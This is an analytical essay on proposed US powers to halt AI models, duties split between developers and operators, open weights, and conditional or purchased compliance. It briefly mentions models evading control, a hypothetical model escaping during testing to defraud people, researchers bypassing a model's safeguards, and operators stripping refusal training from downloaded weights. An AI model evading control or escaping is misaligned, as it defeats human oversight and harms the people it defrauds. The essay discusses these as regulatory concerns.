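He argues that the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage because American law does not bind Chinese developers. He compares AI with commercial drones, where he says years of approvals held American companies back while China came to dominate the market. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win more customers. Neither man offers evidence about AI itself. For a model that runs on the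 developer's own servers, the switch probably costs little, since Anthropic cut off every user of two models in June 2026. The risk of a sudden order is likely to cost developers more, especially in business with foreign customers who need a reliable supplier.

The objection that applies best to this bill is that officials could abuse it. Thierer argues that a government switch over any information or communications system is extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, and he raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. According to Reason, a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch failed partly over similar fears. Lieu replies that the government needs clear authority and a clear process, and the bill requires a report to Congress on every order. But an official who disliked a chatbot's politics could look for an unintended goal to cite, issue an order with no end date, and leave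 the company to persuade a court. An expiry date would remove much of that danger with little loss of safety, since the Secretary could issue a new order if the threat remained.

Reason reports concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. The timing counts against that, because the sponsors' text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

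### Other designs for a power to halt a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on the same day, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use before anyone is hurt, if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must come from the model helping with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

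The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule, and bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

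Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose more than six weeks of sales to an order that a judge would have struck down. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, which would stop a developer from bringing the same system back under a new name. The bill's section on emergency orders offers no compensation.

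In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to Business Today, the Commerce Department could not suspend a model by itself under the bill, even if it found an imminent risk, and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The thresholds, which resemble the FRONTIER Act's, are more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An independent evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

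Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Cimino argues that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused. He adds that courts already act quickly on urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants. Mowshowitz answers that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, while some AI accidents would be irreversible. He would take the model down first and argue afterwards. He also objects to the thresholds, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fall far below them.

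Americans for Responsible Innovation supports Lieu's bill, but its own blueprint would put tighter limits on the official. Under the blueprint, a senior official named in the statute could immediately halt a model's development or use, or recall it from service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force during an expedited review, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period.

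| | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | With what appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | No limit | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk; written finding for a final order | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Hearing at the department; federal district court in Washington after a final order; then D.C. Circuit |
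| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable and imminent danger above the casualty or damage threshold | No fixed period reported | Presumably the ordinary appeal from a district court |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint | Named senior official, then a court | Substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, for the court to uphold the order | 72 hours, longer if the government goes to court | Ordinary appeal from the court's ruling |

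Suppose that on a Friday evening an evaluator finds that a released model gives novices complete instructions for a biological weapon. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary probably could not act yet, because no covered incident has occurred. Under the FRONTIER Act or the blueprint, an official could halt the model that night. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would first have to find a judge to approve the halt. That might take only hours, but the model would stay available until the judge agreed.

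A developer wrongly shut down for three days would lose some revenue and goodwill, while the same delay in stopping a dangerous system could let someone get instructions for a weapon. This favours letting an official act first and requiring the official to go to a judge soon afterwards, as the blueprint does. The case for Anthropic's sequence is stronger if officials would use the power as a threat, because a company might give in to an improper demand to avoid even a short shutdown.

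### Where the proposals stand

As of late November 2026, Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. In November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking House post.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan's planned revision, which would keep stricter state laws, had no published text in late November. Anthropic has shared its draft with a few congressional offices and says it will revise parts of it. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation has not become a bill.

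Bills that do not pass by 3 January must start again in the new Congress. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A Republican president could still veto what they pass, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

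### Restricting models without a new law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models without waiting for Congress to act. TensorFeed, a technology news site, reported that developers could choose to show the government a model before releasing it, and officials would then have up to 30 days to check it for security risks, especially in hacking. The order also stated that the relevant section did not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

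Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model could then find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

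The controls barred access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later in June, and Anthropic restored the models.

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The firm says the department acted without a formal process or prior notice to customers, and that criminal penalties backed the action. As the department used it in June, this power controlled only who could receive the technology. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept its American customers, but the order would then have done little about an American who wanted to misuse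 the model.

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of trusted partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned open access. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models and declined to publish it.

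### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when it can be released to the public, which are the main decisions a licensing authority makes. OpenAI announced its limited release exactly two weeks after Anthropic lost two products overnight, and the think tank infers that OpenAI understood what might happen if it refused. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims more broadly that the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

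There are good reasons not to call this licensing. No statute or published rule required OpenAI to get permission before it released GPT-5.6, and the executive order disclaims any such requirement. The export controls applied to two models, restricted only foreign nationals and ended within weeks. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to limit the initial release of a model that was good at hacking. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, would introduce licensing openly. Companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying advanced models, and each model would need approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

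"Licensing" is therefore the wrong word for the law, but it is close to what a developer's lawyers must now plan for, although two episodes are thin evidence for a settled system. The arrangement is in one respect harder on companies than a licence would be, because a licence applicant can usually read the criteria, demand a decision and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal against, and the criteria remain secret. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, which accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, imagines officials approving one party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other.

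The FRONTIER Act would try to end such improvisation by making its own emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Business Today reports that Anthropic's draft has a similar clause, though Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause, so it would add Homeland Security's new power to the existing ones.

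Even the FRONTIER Act's clause might not have prevented the events of June. The Commerce Department could have said that it was keeping hacking tools from foreign nationals, a reason that does not depend on an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also make improper restrictions unenforceable, but that would make little difference when the government only makes a request. OpenAI could already have refused, and may have agreed because it feared what the government would do next.

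## Dividing the duty between developer and operator

Only the company that runs a system can shut it down, so a shutdown duty is fairly easy to assign. The duty to take most other safety measures could fall on the developer that trained the model, the operator that puts it to use, or both. Law and economics scholars often recommend giving the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whom they call the cheapest cost avoider.

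The cost of a safety measure includes the cost of finding out what is needed. Suppose 200 operators build school tutors on one developer's model. If the developer can block nerve-agent recipes for $1 million, while each operator would pay $50,000 for its own filter, giving the duty to the developer saves $9 million. But if the danger depends on something only a school knows, such as which pupils are in distress, the developer would have to collect that information from every school, and the operators could probably meet the duty for less.

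*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a related test. It treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computing hardware to the records of what the system did, and would make whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. This is usually the company that can fix the failure at the lowest cost, because a company can't cheaply fix something it doesn't control. An exception is a cloud provider, which controls the servers that run the chemistry tutor but would be a poor judge of chemistry lessons.

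### Refusals, logs and human approval

Refusal training should be mainly the developer's responsibility. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that changing the model prevents forbidden output more reliably than having every downstream company add its own overlapping safeguards. Few operators could train a replacement, since a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs an estimated $100 million or more, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). The same paper notes that general models often do badly in fields such as healthcare and law, where specialist organisations hold confidential data. A hospital knows which questions about lethal doses its doctors have good reason to ask, while a developer that has to guess will refuse too much or too little. The developer should therefore train the general refusals and let operators set narrower rules for their own users.

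The duty to keep logs is harder to assign. Suppose the education company turns its tutor into an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and lets it order supplies for school laboratories. The developer's servers record the model's request for two litres of acid, but only the operator's systems show whether the order went through and which teacher's account paid for it. The operator can keep the fuller record more cheaply, but an investigator would also need the developer to identify the model version that made the request.

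In the EU, the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system must each keep logs, but only those under its own control, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. If the company that supplies the ordering software held the only copy of a log, neither duty would clearly cover it.

The operator is mostly responsible for human approval of high-stakes steps, because it has the staff and knows the stakes. An order for concentrated acid, for example, is routine at a university but alarming at a primary school. But staff can approve a step only if the agent shows what it is about to do and waits. The developer has to design that pause, so a rule that addressed only the operator could leave trained staff unable to intervene.

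For all three measures, then, the principle is more naturally used to assign tasks within a measure than to assign whole measures. It also treats each company's behaviour as fixed, which is a weakness because one company may do less once the law makes the other responsible for safety.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this problem as a game between a "generalist" (the developer) and a "domain specialist" (roughly the operator). The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's performance and in its safety. The operator sees the result and decides how much to add to each before selling the product. The companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion. Each pays for its own work and tries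 to maximize its profit. If either walks away, both earn nothing.

A simpler version of the game, in which safety is the only choice, is enough to show what goes wrong. Call the developer's level of safety *a* and the finished product's level *b*. Revenue equals *b*, and suppose the companies split it equally. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

- developer's profit = *b*/2 − *a*²
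- operator's profit = *b*/2 − (*b* − *a*)²

Without any rule, the operator earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. It stops at 0.25, because adding more would cost more than it earns. The developer has the same revenue and costs, so it also stops at 0.25. The product's total safety is then 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the finished product to reach 0.4 and places that duty on the operator alone. This rule cuts safety from the 0.5 that the market already delivers to 0.4, because the developer can now invest nothing, knowing that the operator must reach 0.4 by itself. Revenue falls to 0.4, and the developer keeps 0.2 with no costs, which is more than it made before. The operator spends 0.4² = 0.16 and is left with 0.04, which is still better than walking away.

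The developer could not have done this without the rule. If it had invested nothing, the operator would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue would have been 0.125. The legal minimum guarantees that the operator will add more than that. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the operator alone lowers safety, and a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing.

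| Minimum required | Developer's safety | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Operator only: 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Operator only: 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer only: 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Developer: 0.5; operator: 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues work out the cases with no minimum and with a minimum for both companies. The other rows follow from their formulas with an equal split. When the developer must reach 0.5 and the operator must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without a rule.

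The two companies would not reach this outcome by agreement. If they both promised to invest more, the operator would still do better by adding only 0.25 when its turn came. The developer would foresee this and cut its own investment first. The law makes both promises believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. Such requests deserve some caution, because the table shows that the developer earns most under a strict rule that binds only the operator. A developer that calls for strict rules on "uses" may want its customers to pay for safety.

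These results hold well beyond one set of numbers. For costs that rise with the square of investment, Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum on the operator alone will lower safety whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a rule. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose how to split revenue after learning of the rule, and some rules still lowered safety under each of three ways of bargaining. A minimum on the developer alone never lowered safety, although minimums on both companies can if both are too weak. The proof that both companies can gain also assumes that safety work and performance work do not strongly reinforce each other. If they do, the market may already reward companies enough for doing both.

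### What the result depends on

The model assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, companies provide no safety unless a rule requires it, so a weak rule can't reduce the amount they provide. The warning therefore applies best to failures that customers notice, such as a tutor that gives wrong answers or a coding agent that deletes files. It applies less to refusing requests for weapons recipes, which brings in almost no revenue, though fear of scandal gives developers some reason to do it.

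The model also assumes that safety is a single quantity and that the operator can make up whatever the developer leaves out. In practice, a teacher who approves chemical orders can't make up for an AI system that explains nerve agents to anyone who asks. Where the operator can't replace the developer's safety work, a developer that cuts that work may end up with a product nobody can legally sell, so it has less reason to cut it.

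The main results cover one developer and one operator. An operator that could easily switch to a safer model would be harder to exploit, but Laufer and colleagues leave the effects of competition to later research. They also assume penalties strict enough that nobody ignores the minimum. "Better off" refers only to the two companies, because their profits don't reflect harm to people the product injures.

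The paper shows how a weak rule could backfire, but it has no data on real companies, so it cannot show how often this happens. It still gives lawmakers a good reason to distrust a mild duty placed only on operators. The safer design adds a duty that requires the developer to do more than it would anyway. To set that duty, the regulator needs to know roughly how much the developer would do without it.

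### What a developer must tell an operator in Europe

The EU's AI Act divides duties for agents, as for other systems, among model providers, system providers and deployers. The results of the game support such a division, although the Act was not based on them. The voluntary code for providers of the most capable models calls for testing a model with tools attached and over long tasks, as well as on single questions. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, these providers must always assess four of the five dangers that Americans for Responsible Innovation lists, all except the automation of AI research.

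A model provider cannot foresee every tool that someone will connect to its model, so the system provider has to keep managing risks after release. A deployer with reason to think that a high-risk system has become dangerous must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules.

The heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents are built for no particular purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and other materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the other materials showed that those uses were feasible and foreseeable.

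Suppose the education company turns a general-purpose assistant into a system that grades chemistry exams. Because the company has changed the assistant's purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original provider stops being responsible for that system. The 2026 amendment (Council of the EU, 2026) requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. Another rule requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models and tools, specifying the information and access the provider needs to comply.

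The education company must show that its system grades accurately, and without that help it might be unable to do so at a reasonable price. Suppose the developer already knows of 40 weaknesses, such as marking down correct answers written in clumsy English, and each would cost an operator $20,000 to discover. If the developer doesn't disclose them, the education company must spend $800,000 to find them, and so must every other company that builds a grading system. The cheapest-preventer principle therefore assigns the duty to disclose known flaws to the company that has already found them.

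An operator cannot discover some facts however much it spends. If the exam papers it uses for testing were also in the model's training data, the system may score well on them and badly on new papers, and only the developer can check whether they were. The operator also needs the developer to tell it when the model changes, because tests of the old model may not apply to the new one. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that when companies communicate poorly, a flaw in one model update can spread to countless products. Fining the education company for such a flaw would punish it for something it could not have known.

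The amendment leaves a gap because the original provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The education company would then have all the duties of a provider but no right to the documents. That is fair to a developer that really doesn't want such customers, but another developer could state the restriction, keep selling to companies that ignore it, and not tell them about the flaws. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, although a supplier can decline to sell.

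Contracts also link only the companies that sign them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon", a limit that leaves companies able to see little beyond their direct contract partners. If a specialist fine-tuned the assistant, the education company may have no contract with the original developer, and a teacher's report of a failure has to pass through two companies before it reaches the developer. A mandate could close much of this gap by requiring each company to pass safety warnings along in both directions.

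American courts may eventually have to divide responsibility themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* presents California's lawsuit against OpenAI as a test of whether existing law can hold companies accountable for their agents. But OpenAI both developed and operated the agents in that case, so the court may not need to decide how a developer and a separate operator would share responsibility.

### Models that anyone can download

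When a model's weights are published, an operator with its own copy can test the model as much as it likes, and no developer can change it overnight. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) counts this control as an advantage of open models. The paper reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists organised by Mozilla and Columbia University, and argues that safety depends at least as much on the surrounding system as on the model. That is persuasive for an operator that wants to be safe, but publishing the weights gives the same control to operators that don't, which is a worse problem than the one it solves.

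Most models that developers host come with built-in safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers. Companies that build on open models must assemble their own from tools that often duplicate each other or don't work together, as François and colleagues acknowledge. If the education company moved its tutor to a downloaded model to save money, the tutor would have no filtering or logging under a law that placed those duties only on developers.

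Refusal training is the difficult measure, because an operator that has the weights can undo it at almost no cost. In the simple game, the operator can only add to the safety the developer provides. But if the weights are published, the developer could meet its minimum of 0.5 and an operator could then return the product's safety to zero. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but leave it out of their game.

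The EU's ban on nudification apps suggests one way to divide responsibility. A provider breaks the ban if it intends its system to make nudified images, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. A company that published an image generator with a filter anyone could switch off in the settings would probably still be responsible. Someone who retrained the model to remove its safeguards would be responsible for the result.

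Placing the duty on operators who modify a model works tolerably for fake images, because the authorities can pursue the person who made them. It works badly for nerve agents, because punishment comes after the attack. Someone planning an attack will also ignore any duty to keep logs or ask for approval. Inspectors could not watch everyone who might modify a model either, since the platform Hugging Face already held 1.57 million repositories of generative AI models in November 2024.

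For the gravest dangers, a mandate is dependable only if it applies before the developer publishes the model's weights. The developer should have to test the model after a serious attempt to remove its refusals, because some users will try to remove them. If the altered model gives an untrained person meaningful help towards a weapon, the developer should not publish the weights. This would deny honest operators a model they could have used safely, so the rule should count only help that people can't already get from textbooks or existing models. For lesser harms, duties on operators are the better tool. If an authority finds a dangerous copy on rented servers, it can turn to the cloud provider, which can switch off the machines even though the developer cannot.

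## Commands, conditions and paid compliance

A duty to test a model before publishing its weights works only if no developer can opt out, so it has to be a command. For many other measures, a government can order compliance, make it a condition of a benefit, or pay for it.

In an annual outside safety test, an independent laboratory might spend several weeks trying to get nerve-agent instructions from a model, at a hypothetical cost of $2 million per test. A state could order developers to undergo the test. Illinois will order something similar from 2028, although its auditors need not attack the model themselves. A state could instead leave the test voluntary and protect developers that pass it from certain lawsuits. Or the government could hire the laboratory and pay developers for their time and computing.

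| | Order the test | Make it the price of a benefit | Buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every company the law covers | Companies that value the benefit more than the test costs them | Companies that accept the price |
| Cost to the state | Inspectors and court cases | Little public money, though victims may lose claims | About $60 million a year for 30 models |
| Freedom to refuse | None, short of leaving the market or risking the penalty | Real if the company can do business without the benefit | Real, unless the government can compel the sale |
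| Ease of repeal | Needs a new law | Needs a new law, which companies that rely on the benefit will resist | The legislature can stop the money, subject to existing contracts |

The $60 million is based on the roughly 30 models that analysts expect to exceed the American computing threshold by 2027. For the 200 they expect by 2030, the cost would be $400 million a year.

Whether a company accepts a condition depends on how much it has to lose. Suppose a large developer thinks it has a 1% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit over misuse of its model. Protection from such lawsuits is worth about $5 million a year to it, so it runs the $2 million test to get that protection. A small company with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, so at the same risk the protection is worth only $200,000 a year. It skips the test, even though its model could do just as much damage.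 A command would require both companies to run the test.

Paid compliance is easier to end than a command or a condition. That suits a safety measure that may soon be outdated, but a budget dispute could also stop paid safety testing just as models become more dangerous.

### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a conditional mandate. A legislature would create a commission to license private certifying bodies, each with its own published standards for safety and security. A developer could choose a body and submit to an annual audit. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful injury) for other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Without such misconduct, if a criminal used a certified model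 to plan a poisoning, the victims could not sue the developer in tort.

The protection would not cover the developer's own accidents. If a model escaped during testing and began defrauding people, the victims could still sue. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes would also survive.

Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology, like electricity or the telephone, and that fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. He doubts that courts could decide which misuses of a general intelligence its developer should have foreseen. He also fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

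The comparison with telephones is weak for the most serious dangers. A phone company can't stop its lines from carrying fraud, but a developer can train a model to refuse weapons requests and check whether the training works. Ball's certifiers would presumably demand such work, but a fully protected developer would have little financial reason to do more than they asked. Ball also offers milder versions, in which the protection could stop at $500 million of property damage or a set number of deaths, or a court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims prove otherwise. That presumption would preserve more of the incentive to do more, although Ball expects that some companies might then decline to take part.

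According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a law Connecticut enacted in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have offered developers protection from tort liability if they met a private organisation's standards. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the largest developers to hire this kind of organisation.

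The essay, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, argues that developers would typically choose and pay their own examiners, giving the examiners a reason to please them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan shared this concern in California. The essay favors requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

To prevent a race to the bottom among certifiers, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every company it had certified would lose its protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. But this works only if companies expect officials to carry out the threat. If one certifier covered four of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of one company's conduct, and officials might well hesitate.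 The state could remove the incentive to be lenient more directly by assigning examiners and paying them from a common fund. That would sacrifice much of the competition between certifiers that Ball values, but the trade seems worthwhile because examiners could fail a developer without losing business.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature that worries about acting too early can pass a command now and delay when it takes effect. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O’Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule would bind companies only once AI could do the compliance work below a set cost. AI systems would run the safety evaluations, compile the reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. The two authors say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, and their proposal offers something to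 each side.

Compliance costs can be large. California estimated that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its 2018 privacy law. Another study that O'Keefe and Frazier cite found that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Large firms can afford such costs more easily than start-ups, so waiting for cheaper compliance could also protect competition.

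Suppose a law requires the annual outside test only once its price falls from $2 million to $250,000. If the price halves every year, the duty begins after three years. That wait is reasonable for a routine report but much harder to defend for a nerve-agent test, because the progress that makes testing cheaper also makes models more capable, and they may become dangerous before the law requires the test.

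Automation also reduces the cost of changing a product less than it reduces the cost of paperwork. If a cheap test shows that a model gives dangerous answers, the developer still has to retrain the model or delay its release. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that rules can remain costly even when AI does much of the paperwork.

Someone must also decide when the tools are good enough. Developers that dislike the rule will argue that the tools aren't ready, while companies selling them will argue that they are, because the rule would create their market. A legislature could limit the dispute by setting a date by which the rule must take effect, whatever the tools cost by then.

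### What the government may ask for in return

A government that offers a benefit can usually attach terms to it, within limits set by the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Broadly, the government may not use a benefit to pressure someone into giving up a constitutional right, even if it could have refused the benefit. Conditions on federal money for states face separate limits. The Supreme Court developed the main tests for conditions affecting private property in four cases about building permits.

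In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission agreed on condition that they let the public walk across their part of the beach. It argued that the new house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Court rejected the condition because letting people walk along the beach doesn't help people on the road see the ocean. A condition must have an "essential nexus", or link, to the harm that would justify refusing the permit.

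*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a test for how much the government can demand. A shop owner in Oregon wanted a bigger store and a paved car park, and the city demanded some of her land for flood control and a cycle path. The demands were linked to the project, since paving increases runoff and a bigger shop attracts traffic. But the city had found only that the path could offset some of the extra traffic, not that it was likely to. The Court required "rough proportionality" between the demand and the project's effects. The government need not calculate this precisely, but it must look at the particular project.

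The Court later extended these tests in two cases. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner refused to shrink his project or pay for work on public wetlands elsewhere, and the district denied his permit. The Court held that both tests applied even though he had given up nothing and one of the demands was for money. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California county charged a man $23,420 for traffic improvements under a general schedule of fees. The Court held unanimously that conditions set by a legislature are not exempt. It did not decide whether a fee on a whole class of projects must be as closely tailored as a demand on one owner.

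The nexus and proportionality tests apply only if the government would owe compensation for taking the same thing outright. An order to undergo a yearly safety test probably isn't a taking, so the government could probably make one a condition of a licence without meeting either test. A licence that required a developer to give up a tenth of its computers would be more vulnerable to challenge. If the government were concerned about nerve agents, using the computers to test models for weapons knowledge would be linked to that harm, but lending them to climate researchers would not. Even for weapons testing, the government would have to explain why it needed a tenth of the computers and for how long.

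It is unclear how far courts would extend land cases to AI licences. The US Supreme Court was more permissive in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), where pesticide makers had to submit trade secrets to register their products.

### When refusal is a real choice

A useful way to tell a real choice from a command is to compare a company that refuses the government's offer with the same company had there been no offer. Developers have a real choice about Ball's certificate, because those that decline it face the lawsuits they would have faced anyway. The conditions of a compulsory licence work as commands, since a developer that declines the licence has to close the business it covers.

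The government can get around this test by first making developers worse off. Suppose it made them pay for all harm from misuse, however careful they had been, and then offered relief to those that took the annual test. A developer that refused would be no worse off than on the day of the offer, but much worse off than before the liability was imposed. The relief is a genuine benefit if victims needed better protection anyway, but the condition is effectively a command if the government imposed the liability so that it could offer relief in exchange for testing.

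### Compelling a company to sell

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president combine a command with a purchase. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the Act's routine use from its more drastic powers. The government regularly uses it to put its orders, including orders for software, ahead of other customers' orders. The more drastic powers let the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Officials used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War. They have barely used it since, although two administrations drew on the broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

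The government normally pays for what it orders. The regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A developer that had to run government safety tests on its servers could therefore expect its usual price for the computing. That price would not cover the loss of other customers who left because of delays, although the Act protects the company from damages for delays caused by an order. Payment is much less certain if the government allocates a service on its own conditions. A company that thought the price too low might have to argue that the order was a taking.

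Another part of the Defense Production Act, Section 303, lets the government buy without compelling anyone. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes an October 2026 determination that authorised purchases and financial support for petroleum production and refining. A president might use the same section to pay for secure AI testing laboratories, after finding them essential to national defence. Congress has also paid for compliance with particular mandates, including for some telephone equipment under a 1994 wiretap law.

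President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers to require AI companies to report on their training and safety tests. The companies were not paid to comply, and a later order rescinded the requirement. In September 2026, President Trump said the Act and other existing laws already let the government rein in threats from AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported experts' warning that the government had never tested such tools against frontier models, and that the Act was due to expire in December.

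### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to remove limits on Anthropic's AI model Claude. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans.

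On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

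The legal strength of that second threat depended on what he wanted Anthropic to provide. If he wanted the same model under a different contract, the government could argue that it was buying an existing product and rely on its broad power to set conditions. Anthropic could answer that it didn't sell Claude without those limits to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product. By default, companies may reject priority orders for things they don't supply. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government, but considers the question contested.

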